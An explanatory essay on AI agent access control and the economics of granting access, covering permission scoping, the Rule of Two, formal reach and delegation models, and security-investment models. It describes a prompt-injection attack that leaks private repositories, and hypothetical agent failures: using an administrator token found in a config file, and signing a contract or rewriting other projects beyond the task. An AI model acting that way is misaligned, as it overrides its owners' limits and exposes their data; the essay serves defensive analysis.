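# How access and economic incentives shape the damage from AI agent failures

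## What an agent can reach and the three ways it fails

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Companies and individuals use agents to repair code, process invoices, answer mail and run servers, all of which require access to files, accounts or payment systems. Much of the damage from a failure depends on how much access people give the agent, which has little to do with the quality of the model. An agent with an administrator's password can alter or expose everything the administrator could, while one that can only draft text for a person to read does limited harm when it goes wrong.

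### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a task with some context and returns a tool call, a structured request to do something such as read a file or post a comment. The harness, the program that surrounds the model, checks the request against its permission rules and runs it if the rules allow it. Most useful tools act on an outside service, so the request includes a credential (a token, key or password) that lets its holder act on that service. The service checks the credential and either performs the operation or refuses it. The harness adds the result to the model's context, and the loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or something stops it.

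Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that people commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems, and an agent's access depends almost entirely on the system. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security officers, warns that the harness does not isolate anything by itself. Isolation requires a sandbox, an execution environment that prevents the programs inside it from reaching files and networks outside it.

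*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can get authority. A user can delegate it, so that the agent acts on the user's behalf, or an organisation can issue it to the agent's own identity. Delegation is usually easier, because agents run on access controls that engineers built for people and services, and the person who starts the agent already has a working login. In both cases someone sets the authority in advance, and the model typically isn't told how much of it a given step would use.

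### Intended permission and effective authority

Suppose that a developer asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues of one repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A repository holds one project's code, and issues are posts that report bugs or request features; on a public project, strangers can write them. The assistant reaches GitHub through the GitHub MCP server, a program that offers GitHub's operations to agents as tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools.)

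According to Parkinson and colleagues, the assistant needs two read-only tools on one repository for this task. If the developer logs in with a "classic" personal access token that carries the broad `repo` scope, the assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the developer can access. It gets this extra access because a token can do whatever its owner can do within the chosen scopes, and a classic token can't be limited to one repository, as GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains.

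The two read-only tools are the permission intended for the task. The agent's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or service within its reach. Parkinson and colleagues define it as a set of pairs, each made up of an operation and a resource the agent can get that operation performed on. In their example, a user has 50 repositories. If every tool worked on every repository, 40 tools would make 2,000 pairs, and the summary needs two of them. The actual number may be higher, because the token also works on the command line and through GitHub's programming interface. An assistant that can run shell commands and read the file where the token is stored can perform operations that the server offers no tool for.

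Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem of indirect reach in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could get at a certain file, one must check whether he has access to it, whether he can change its access list, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. The search is at least as long for an agent, because a file that one credential opens may contain another credential.

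In 2022, GitHub introduced "fine-grained" tokens alongside its classic ones, and their owners can limit them to chosen repositories and specific permissions (GitHub, 2022). A token with read access to the one repository would have been enough for the summary. It would also have stopped an attack that the security firm Invariant Labs reported in May 2025, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent could still have read the instruction, because every fine-grained token can read all public repositories. But it could not have read the private code or published it, since it would have had no access to the private repositories and no write access.

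Then the developer asks the assistant to fix a failing build, the automated process that compiles and tests the code. That requires permission to write code, which the narrow token lacks, and the next task may involve a different repository. For each change, the developer must return to a settings page, and in some organisations an administrator must approve the new token. According to GitHub, fine-grained tokens do not support contributing to public projects that the user is not a member of, working across several organisations at once, or calling the Checks API, which reports the results of automated tests. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens wherever possible and describes these gaps as temporary, but for now a developer who contributes to other people's open-source projects has a good reason to keep a classic token.

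Limits inside the tool server partly address this problem. GitHub (2025) describes filters that strip invisible characters and hidden text from what the agent reads, a setting that loads only the tools a user names, and a lockdown mode for public repositories. GitHub (2026) announced that the server also hides any tool that a classic token's scopes do not permit, but this does not protect a developer whose token permits too much.

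### Compromise, escalation and persistence

Excess authority does no harm until something goes wrong, and an agent can go wrong in three ways that matter for access.

Compromise means that an attacker gains control of the agent or its credential. Attackers usually take over an agent through prompt injection, planting instructions in content that the agent reads and then follows. For example, an assistant reads an issue containing a hidden instruction and copies private code into a public page.

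Privilege escalation means gaining access beyond what anyone intended for the task. For example, when GitHub rejects the assistant's push of a fix, the assistant finds an administrator's token in a configuration file and uses that.

Runaway task persistence means that an agent keeps working towards the goal past the point, scope or budget the operator intended. For example, the assistant repairs the failing build, then rewrites four other projects that depend on it.

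Of the three failures, only compromise requires an attacker, although an attacker can also provoke escalation or persistence. OpenAI gives a case of persistence in which every component behaves as its owner configured it. An agent that processes invoices detects that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew the subscription so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount under the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A human clerk would recognise a new commitment and ask, and conventional software would stop because the case fell outside its rules, but the agent may infer that renewal serves the task. Better defences against prompt injection would not prevent this, because the agent read no hostile text.

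An attack can also be hard to distinguish from a mistake. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had a licence to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler would also write debugging output to any file a user named. The company's billing records were in that same system directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the compiler overwrote the records. No component malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for each write.

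Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. A coding assistant with a classic token closely fits this description. A stranger who writes an issue cannot open the developer's private repositories, but the assistant can, and it reads the stranger's text in the same context as the developer's request. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user could then give the compiler only files the user was entitled to write. This remedy is harder to apply to an agent that picks its own targets from a stream of text.

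### Limiting what a failure can reach

The classic answer to all three failures is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason was that this limits the damage from "an accident or error", so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. Few systems come near it in practice. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud account holders used 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows were over-privileged.

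Agents make the principle even harder to apply, because "the job" keeps changing. A payroll program needs the same access every month, but a general-purpose assistant may need to read issues at nine o'clock and write code at ten, and may turn out to need other access halfway through a task. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noted that fixed permissions are fairly easy to design, and that much of the complexity comes from permissions that change at a running program's request.

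When an agent needs more access than its immediate task requires, it matters how far one failure can spread. An agent's blast radius is the set of resources and effects that a single mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorization is needed. OpenAI similarly recommends asking what the most consequential outcome is that the agent can produce before another independent decision. Written instructions to the model do not count as such a decision. In Jarmak's analysis of a database deletion where the agent could reach both the data and the backups, blast radius depends on what the agent is able to do, and a warning in the prompt does not reduce it.

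With an approval prompt, a person can allow or refuse the agent's next action. This can supply the independent decision, but only for the step the prompt covers. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each outgoing message controls whether it is sent, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may have another permitted way to pass them on.

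Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this concern about combinations into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to validate what the agent does. The rule builds on programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication.

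The coding assistant with the classic token has all three properties because it reads strangers' issues, can open private code and can write. With the narrow read token, it has only the first, untrusted input. Under the rule, a token that can write only to that one public repository is a better fix for the failing build than returning to the classic token. It gives the assistant untrusted input and an outward channel but no private data, provided that nothing sensitive depends on the repository. Moving private code into a public project can bring all three properties together whichever token the assistant uses.

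Meta and Parkinson and colleagues disagree about how strictly to apply the rule over time. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and later open internal data in the same session, provided its outward channel is permanently closed before it opens the data. The scheme that Parkinson and colleagues propose would block this sequence. It counts every property the session has ever had, because information stays in the model's context after access to its source ends. The stricter reading is safer where nobody can be sure that every channel is closed, but it blocks more legitimate work. Under either reading, the rule is meant to protect against compromise. Meta states that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so the invoice agent could satisfy the rule and still renew the contract. Meta also says that the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace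 it.

### Expected harm, and the choice it leaves

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, put these considerations into one expression:

Expected harm = P(failure) × exposure × action authority × propagation

P(failure) is the chance that the agent goes wrong. Exposure is the value at risk in the system the agent touches, such as the worth of the private code. Action authority is how much the agent may change without a human. Propagation is the number of further steps, including tool calls and work passed to other agents, before somebody catches the failure. Classical risk analysis uses only probability and impact. The expression adds authority and propagation because an agent takes actions and can keep taking them after a failure.

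Because the factors are multiplied, cutting any one of them cuts expected harm by the same proportion. A narrower access token that reduced authority to a twentieth would lower expected harm as much as a model that failed one-twentieth as often, and the token takes only a few minutes to create. Darapaneni and colleagues stress that authority and propagation are governance choices, which an organisation can alter without changing the model.

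They also call the expression conceptual and uncalibrated. Authority and propagation have no agreed unit, and the factors are not independent. The narrow GitHub token, for example, reduces both exposure and authority. Taken literally, the definition of authority as what an agent may *change* would give a read-only agent an expected harm of zero, even if it could read secrets and pass them on. Authority therefore has to include reading and sending. With that change, the product is a useful checklist, but it can't be used to calculate how much a particular permission adds to a loss.

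A classic token lets the developer move from a summary to a build to another repository without stopping, but it leaves all of those repositories exposed if the agent follows a planted instruction or takes a task too far. A narrow token limits the damage from a failure, but it brings interruptions and requests for approval, and it prevents the agent from doing some tasks. Developers choose between convenience and containment when they create tokens, as do vendors when they set an agent's defaults and platforms when they decide which permissions exist. The people who would bear the loss are not always among those who choose.

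## Formal models of how damage grows with access

Darapaneni and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying authority by other factors, so doubling authority doubles the expected harm. Real permissions don't scale this evenly, because one more permission may add nothing to what an agent can damage and the next may expose a whole company. Formal models of access relate the growth in damage to four things: which resources an agent can reach, which permissions it holds at the same time, which other agents it can direct or influence, and how long it keeps access that it isn't using.

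### Reach

The simplest model is a permission graph, a set of points joined by arrows. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the points are "sources" such as users, agents and calendars, and an arrow means that one source may access or influence another. User A, for example, has an arrow to A's calendar but none to B's. An engineer can find everything a failure could reach by following the arrows from the agent, then the arrows from each point they lead to, until there are no new points.

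Damage measured this way grows in jumps. Suppose an agent can read ten project folders and its operator adds an eleventh. If the new folder contains only drawings, the agent's reach grows by one folder. If it contains the password to a server with 300 customer databases, the reach grows by the folder, the server and all 300 databases. But if the agent could already get to that server by another route, the password adds nothing. The number of permissions is therefore a poor guide to potential damage, which depends heavily on what each permission lets the agent reach.

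In the database deletion that Jarmak analyses, the agent could reach both the live data and the backups because both accepted a credential it already held. Jarmak recommends putting authority over backups in a separate administrative domain that the agent can't reach even by requesting more access in the normal way. Removing only the agent's permission to delete backups may not be enough, because it may still be able to get the same result indirectly, for example by shortening how long the company keeps them.

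A graph counts everything the agent could reach, however unlikely the agent is to go there. One argument for this caution is that nobody can fully predict what an agent will do. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, support this argument with a result from computer science: no program can determine, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop. They construct an agent that performs a forbidden deletion only if a given program stops. A perfect checker of agents could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible. The proof rules out a checker that works for every agent, but little follows from it about any particular agent. A company with good evidence about how its agent behaves would learn more by weighting each arrow by how likely the agent is to follow it.

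### Combination

In an ordinary graph, an agent with two permissions can reach only what it could reach with one or the other, so if neither leads to a disaster, holding both can't either. Meta's rule of two concerns leaks through prompt injection, where the danger comes from an agent having untrusted input, private data and an outward channel all at once. An ordinary graph can't represent this danger because each arrow starts from only one of these.

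*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) handles such cases with a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several points and applies only when the agent holds all of them. The calculation starts with the agent's set of capabilities, adds the result of every arrow whose starting points are all in the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. The agent is safe if the final set contains nothing on a list of forbidden outcomes.

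*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe on their own but unsafe when combined. The smallest example needs three points, such as reading private data, sending messages out, and a leak that requires both. An ordinary graph can express this only by adding an artificial point that stands for "both together". Removing a capability never makes a safe agent unsafe in this model, because none of its capabilities are protective. In practice, an agent that lost the right to make a backup before a risky change could do more damage.

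The expected loss from adding a permission depends on what the agent can already do. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent's private data is worth $500,000, and that there is a 2% chance each year that someone plants an instruction to publish the data and an agent able to obey it does so. An agent with all three properties (access to the data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out) has an expected loss of 2% of $500,000, or $10,000 a year. If any of the three is missing, the expected loss by this route is zero.

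Whichever of the three properties comes last adds the whole $10,000 loss. A company whose agent already handles private data and sends mail takes on the loss when it lets the agent read public posts. It would take on the same loss if outgoing mail were the last property added instead. The loss a permission adds depends on what else the agent can do, so three managers who each assess only the property they approve will each find no risk. Removing any one property avoids the full $10,000 loss, so the company can give up the one it needs least. The calculation covers only this route to a loss.

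In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proposes a gateway outside the model that blocks dangerous combinations of actions. The gateway records which types of action the agent has taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can then produce a forbidden outcome, provided that the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the gateway checks actions one at a time.

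This protection depends heavily on the list of forbidden pairs being complete. Muruaga ran the gateway's rules against InjecAgent, a public collection of prompt-injection tests with 544 data-stealing cases. With the full list, the rules blocked every attack. With one pair missing, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. A list of pairs can also miss a three-step leak, in which the agent reads a confidential file, writes the contents somewhere else and sends them through an internal channel, so the gateway also forbids some longer sequences. It can't do much about a single harmful action that the agent has permission to take. In InjecAgent's other 510 cases, where the attacker wants to cause harm directly, 60.4% of attacks still succeeded.

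The gateway also made agents complete fewer of their users' tasks. In AgentDojo, another set of tests, the completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points even when Muruaga simulated a person who approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points without those approvals.

### Delegation

Agents can pass tasks to other agents, and some can approve other agents' requests. A review of an agent's own permissions will miss both. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives the example of an agent that cannot access sensitive data but can approve someone else's access, which Parisel calls gatekeeping. The difficulty is old. Parisel cites Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who showed in 1976 that once permissions can change, it is generally hard to determine whether someone could ever acquire a particular right.

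Parisel's alternative to reviewing permissions one by one is "least autonomy", which limits what an agent can do together with the agents it can influence. The framework first measures how far apart two actions are in a company. It arranges the company's resources as a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, its divisions at depth 1 and so on, and defines the distance between two actions as:

Distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

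D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, at depth 1. With F at 1.75, a sensitive resource in Finance and another in Engineering are 0.219 apart. Two resources with the same F are 0.875 apart if only the company as a whole contains both, because each level up the tree multiplies the distance by four.

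The framework then draws an arrow of influence from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The arrow counts only if the distance between the actions involved meets a threshold that the company sets. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along these arrows.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may contain two actions further apart than a set limit. The company must have explicitly authorised every arrow. No two agents may form a dangerous combination, such as when one agent can both influence another and approve that agent's access.

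In Parisel's worked example, a finance agent can write wire transfers and add entries to a queue that authorises signing. A second agent reads that queue and can read a release manifest in Engineering. The finance agent's own actions are at most 0.055 apart. Including the second agent's actions raises the maximum distance to 0.219, well under the limit of 0.5. The pair still fails because an entry in the queue can authorise access to the manifest. In another pair, an agent seeking approval for a release writes the evidence that the approving agent reads, so the approval is not an independent check.

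The framework identifies arrangements that deserve a review, but it can't estimate how much loss they would cause. Its distances reflect a company's structure rather than the size of a loss, so two actions on the same resource are at distance zero even if one reads it and the other deletes it. An arrow of influence does not prove that data flows along it. The results also depend on an accurate description of the company's resources, approval rights and boundaries.

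Muruaga takes up a narrower question, which is whether damage can grow as one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third. The model assigns each resource a damage score between 0 and 1 and gives each agent a damage budget. An agent's blast radius is then:

Reachable resources = resources in scope with a score no higher than (budget ceiling − budget already used)

When an agent delegates, the gateway gives the sub-agent only the overlap between the parent's scope and the sub-agent's role. It also sets the sub-agent's budget ceiling no higher than the parent's and counts what the parent has already used against it. Because scope can't widen and the remaining budget can't rise, the sub-agent can reach only what the parent could. The same argument applies to each further delegation, which proves that blast radius never grows down the chain.

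The proof depends on the rule that a sub-agent inherits its parent's used budget. Suppose an agent's scope covers a test server with a score of 0.1, a customer database with 0.5 and a payment system with 0.7. Its ceiling is 0.8 and it has used 0.2, so 0.6 remains and it can't reach the payment system. If a sub-agent with the same scope and ceiling started with the full 0.8, it could reach the payment system, and the parent could get around its own limit by delegating. Under the rule, the sub-agent has at most 0.6, so it can't reach the payment system either.

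The theorem allows blast radius to stay the same along the whole chain. If each agent passes on its full scope and none uses any budget, the last agent can reach as much as the first. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the damage scores are right. If an engineer mistakenly gives the payment system a score of 0.1, the proof remains valid and every agent in the chain may be able to reach that system. Muruaga tested the software on 99 delegation scenarios with two to eight steps, and all produced the expected result. This is evidence that the software follows the model, but it can't establish whether the scores match real losses.

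Muruaga and Parisel also differ over how much damage an attacker can do by taking over a sub-agent. Muruaga concludes that the damage can't exceed the sub-agent's own scope and budget. Parisel treats every channel between two agents as two-way, because a sub-agent's answer can carry a planted instruction back to the agent that delegated the task. If the parent follows that instruction, the damage can extend to the parent's wider scope. A narrow sub-agent therefore contains an attack only if its parent treats its answers as untrusted. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares positions in the chain.

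### Time

An agent that needs write access for 20 minutes often keeps it for months. Throughout that time, an attacker or a mistaken agent could use it. To account for this, Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which the agent permanently has a little access and each minute of additional access uses up part of a budget.

The baseline is the agent's permanent access. In the GitHub example, it lets the coding assistant read the issues of two public repositories. The user also sets an envelope, the most the agent may hold without a change of policy, which here includes reading and writing the code in all 50 of the user's repositories. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling of actions and combinations that the agent can't buy at any price, such as deleting a repository or holding all three rule-of-two properties in one session.

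The agent requests a lease from a separate program, the credential issuer, when it needs access beyond its baseline. The issuer checks the request against the envelope and the ceiling, then checks whether the budget can support it. Read leases last at most 60 minutes and write leases at most 20. When a lease expires, the issuer withdraws the access whether or not the agent cooperates. The agent can also return access early to save money. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

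The price depends on what the access permits and on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9, where administering means changing settings or permissions. The basic price is:

Cost per minute = total weight of extra access × 1/(1 − proximity to the ceiling)

Proximity is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already has. A session with one of the three rule-of-two properties has a proximity of 1/3 and a multiplier of 1.5. With two properties, the proximity is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. With all three, the multiplier would be infinite, and the issuer refuses the request. Repeated requests add a surcharge that fades over time.

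The multiplier applies to all the extra access the agent holds, so a new permission can raise the charge for existing ones. An assistant that has read public issues already has untrusted input, and the scheme charges it 1.5 units a minute to read a public repository's code. If it also asks to write to that repository, it gains a way to send information out, and the multiplier rises to 3. The charge for reading and writing together is then 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units a minute. The scheme thus accounts for the danger of combining permissions, which a fixed charge for each permission would miss.

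Holding time has a large effect even before the multiplier is applied. An agent that keeps write access for an eight-hour day accumulates 480 × 3 = 1,440 weighted minutes, while one that keeps it for 20 minutes accumulates 60. If an attack were equally likely at every minute of the day, it would be 24 times as likely to occur during the eight hours of access as during the 20 minutes. The budget makes it difficult to keep access all day. In the example, it has a capacity of 600 units. Write access with a multiplier of 3 uses 9 units a minute and the budget refills at 5 a minute, so a full budget would last 150 minutes, and the surcharge for renewing leases would shorten that.

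Parkinson and colleagues prove that, over any period, an agent's weighted minutes can't exceed its starting budget plus refills and any extra credit the owner approves. They point out that this limits exposure but not harm, because a disclosure can take seconds. In their simulated attack, a planted instruction makes the assistant request one private repository after another so that it can publish the code. The budget stops it after eight repositories, but by then it has held each one for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read it. The ceiling prevents publication by refusing the outward channel. The researchers recommend either banning access whose misuse can't be undone or requiring approval for each use.

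The proof also assumes that every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer. Parkinson and colleagues consider this their most demanding assumption, and a tool that keeps its own password breaks it. The design is untested. They chose the simulation's figures to illustrate the mechanism, and they leave the question of whether agents respond to prices at all to experiments. The prices are also not estimates of loss. The designers set the price of administering at nine times the price of reading because they wanted a steep scale, and nobody measured the damage from either.

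### Where priced access came from

Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea of pricing access by risk to a 2004 report on secret documents by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Defense Department. JASON thought the government shared too few of these documents. According to *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (Secrecy News, 2004), the group proposed that the government first decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing each year, then share information until the risk reached that level. JASON argued that trying to minimise risk was a mistake, since an organisation that accepts no risk has to stop all its operations.

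Tokens would keep the total within the limit. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document on a screen for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens. For example, the Washington Times (2004) reported that showing someone a document once on a secure terminal is less risky than handing over a paper copy. People would have a reason to choose the form that required fewer tokens when it was good enough for the job.

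Later designs adapted the idea for company employees. Researchers in 2007 and 2008 added a band of risky but permissible requests between "allow" and "deny", and a market where employees could buy risk tokens. A 2010 scheme gave each employee a periodic budget for exceptional access and punished those who ran out. In 2012 and 2013, Salim and colleagues designed a system that charged for every use of a permission and made some combinations infinitely expensive. They worried that users would find constant decisions burdensome and would spend any leftover budget before the period ended. They also found it hard to put a price on every task.

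An agent can compare prices at every step without getting tired, which removes one of these objections. But the earlier schemes relied on people wanting to avoid an audit or a punishment, which an agent doesn't fear, so Parkinson and colleagues have the issuer enforce the budget whether or not the agent takes it into account. JASON started from the amount of money or data that the owner had decided it could tolerate losing, whereas a budget of 600 units in Parkinson and colleagues' scheme doesn't correspond to any such amount.

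## Economic models of how much access to grant

To decide whether access is worth granting, economists measure a system's earnings and the losses from its failures in the same unit, then find the choice with the largest net gain.

### Protecting an asset whose vulnerability is given

Much of the economics of security spending builds on a model from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which predates AI agents. The model calculates how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. The firm takes two numbers as given. The potential loss, L, is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. Without further spending, the expected loss is vL.

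Spending an amount z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. This gives:

Net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending on security until the next dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, the potential loss is $400,000 and an attack on the unprotected information always succeeds. The first $100,000 of security halves the chance of success, preventing $200,000 of expected loss. The next dollar would prevent only one dollar of expected loss, so the firm should stop there, having spent a quarter of the original expected loss. A second $100,000 would lower the chance only from a half to a third, preventing about $67,000 of expected loss.

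The best amount to spend on security is always below the expected loss, because even perfect security can't prevent more than that loss. For two broad families of the function S, Gordon and Loeb proved a tighter limit of 1/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. They left open whether this limit holds for other functions, and later work that relaxed one of their conditions found cases where it makes sense to spend up to 100% of the expected loss.

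They also found that firms shouldn't always spend the most on protecting the most vulnerable information. In one of the two families, a firm with the same $400,000 at stake should spend nothing if vulnerability is below about 0.1, because the information is already fairly safe, or above about 0.7, because the money would achieve too little. An agent that reads strangers' text could well be in this upper range if filters don't reliably stop planted instructions.

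A firm in that position might do better to reduce what the agent can reach, but Gordon and Loeb's model doesn't include this choice. They remark that a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground is completely invulnerable but also completely inaccessible, yet their formula assigns no value to access. Farrow (2016) observes in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* that they gained their insight by separating information from the rest of the firm's economic activity. The model can therefore help a company decide how much to spend on protecting a database, but not whether to give an agent access to it.

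### When deployment creates the risk

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, makes the risk depend on the firm's own use of AI. The damage from a breach grows with authority exposure, Choi's term for the data access, workflow reach and delegated rights attached to a deployed AI system. The firm chooses how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on security, and its aim is to maximise:

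Profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

- α is deployment, or how widely the firm builds AI into its work.
- d is security spending, such as monitoring and incident response.
- θ is the capability of the AI.
- μ is readiness, or how well the firm has organised its work to benefit from AI.
- λ is loss severity, or how much damage a breach does given the barriers the firm has already built between its systems.

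A firm earns (θ + μ)α from deploying AI at level α and pays α²/2 to reorganise work around it, a cost that grows faster than deployment itself. The chance of a breach is α/(α + d), where d is security spending. It equals a half when deployment and security spending are equal, and it falls as spending rises. The damage from a breach is λαθ. It depends on capability, θ, because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems broader access before they have the controls to contain them. Under this assumption, a more capable AI with the same access would do no extra damage.

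To find the best security spending, take deployment as fixed for a moment. One more unit of spending costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by λα²θ/(α + d)². The firm should spend until the two are equal, which happens when α + d = α√(λθ). Hence:

Best security spending: d* = α(√(λθ) − 1)

This applies when λθ is above 1. Otherwise even the first unit of spending costs more than it saves, and the firm spends nothing.

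With d* in place, the chance of a breach is 1/√(λθ). Deployment has dropped out, because a firm that deploys twice as much also spends twice as much on defence. The expected loss is α√(λθ), and adding the spending gives a total security cost of α(2√(λθ) − 1). Subtracting this from the benefit of deployment leaves a profit of [θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)]α − α²/2, which is greatest when α equals the expression in square brackets:

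Best deployment: α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

A small increase in capability, θ, raises the benefit of each unit of deployment at a rate of 1 and the security cost at a rate of √(λ/θ). When θ is below λ, the cost grows faster than the benefit, so better AI leads the firm to deploy less. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. It requires λ to be above 1, and it ends when θ reaches λ, because the security cost grows only with the square root of capability.

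### Two firms and one upgrade

Suppose two firms both have a readiness of 5. One has weak containment, with a loss severity of 4, and the other has strong containment, with a severity of 1. Each considers upgrading from an AI with capability 1 to one with capability 4. These numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how the model behaves.

| | Weak containment, old AI | Weak containment, new AI | Strong containment, old AI | Strong containment, new AI |
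|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Security spending | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Chance of a breach | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Damage per breach | 12 | 32 | 5 | 24 |
| Expected loss | 6 | 8 | 5 | 12 |
| Profit | 4.5 | 2 | 12.5 | 18 |

For the firm with weak containment, the new AI raises the benefit of each unit of deployment from 6 to 9 and the security cost of each unit from 3 to 7. The firm cuts deployment from 3 to 2 and doubles its security spending. Breaches become half as likely, but each does nearly three times as much damage, so the expected loss rises from 6 to 8.

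Profit also falls, so this firm would rather keep the old AI. Choi calls this the sandboxing trap. Deployment begins to recover once capability passes 4, but profit doesn't return to its original level until capability reaches 9. So a firm can have good reason to reject an upgrade even when the new AI's capability is past the point where the paradox ends.

The firm with strong containment deploys more after the upgrade and earns more. Its breach chance is 1 with the old AI because, Choi explains, so little is at stake that the firm leaves the extra exposure from AI undefended. With the new AI, both firms spend 6 on security, but the one with strong containment deploys three times as much. Monitoring makes a breach less likely, while barriers between systems limit what a breach can reach. In this example, the upgrade pays only for the firm with strong barriers.

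With the new AI, the firm with strong containment has a higher total expected loss than the other firm, 12 compared with 8. It expects to lose half as much per unit of deployment, but it deploys three times as much. A manager who judged containment only by total losses would conclude that it had failed, even though the firm's profit is nine times as high.

Containment is also worth more with better AI. Moving from weak to strong containment adds 8 to profit with the old AI and 16 with the new one. Suppose the stronger containment costs 10. A firm with weak containment and the old AI earns 4.5. It would earn 2 if it only upgraded the AI, 2.5 if it only improved containment, and 8 if it did both. A firm that assessed the two projects separately would therefore reject both, even though together they would raise its profit.

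This may partly explain why firms put up with weak containment for so long. Choi shows that if each further improvement costs more than the one before, a firm can rationally stop well short of fixing the problem, and calls the unfixed part "rational security debt". Operating units may also resist restrictions that slow their work, and managers may struggle to audit what fast-changing systems can access.

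### How much depends on the assumptions

The paradox depends most on the assumption that access grows with capability. Choi tests this assumption by letting exposure grow more slowly than capability or not at all. If the new AI got the same access as the old one, the firm with weak containment would raise deployment from 3 to 6 instead of cutting it to 2. In this example, where capability quadruples, deployment falls only if the upgrade multiplies exposure by more than about three.

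Nobody has measured how fast exposure grows as agents become more capable. Choi cites surveys in which most organisations report giving agents more access than they need, but acknowledges that the surveys don't show whether more capable systems get more access. No existing dataset records this. A firm can also deliberately keep access from rising with capability. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that least privilege for each task is feasible, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work.

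Narrow access may not completely prevent the potential damage from growing as models improve. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes an agent's effective capability as the product of its tool access and its reasoning ability. If that is right, a better model with unchanged permissions could do more damage, for instance by finding an indirect route to a credential that a weaker model would miss. Choi's equation does not include this effect.

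The model also assumes that the firm knows its losses and responds to them sensibly. Gordon and Loeb warned that there is no simple way to determine the probability of an attack or the size of the loss, and a mistake can be expensive. Suppose the firm with weak containment believes its loss severity is 1 when it is really 4. With the new AI, it would choose a deployment of 6 and security spending of 6, expecting a profit of 18. A breach would actually do 96 of damage rather than the 24 it assumed, so its expected loss would be 48 and its expected profit −18. Because this firm would deploy more when AI improved, its behaviour would not show the paradox.

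The paradox therefore describes what a well-informed firm should do, and relying on firms to hold back in practice would be risky. Competition could weaken their caution further. Choi notes that a firm might adopt a more capable system at a loss if its rivals had already improved their containment and adopted it. The equation also includes only the firm's own losses, and Choi treats harm to outsiders in an extension.

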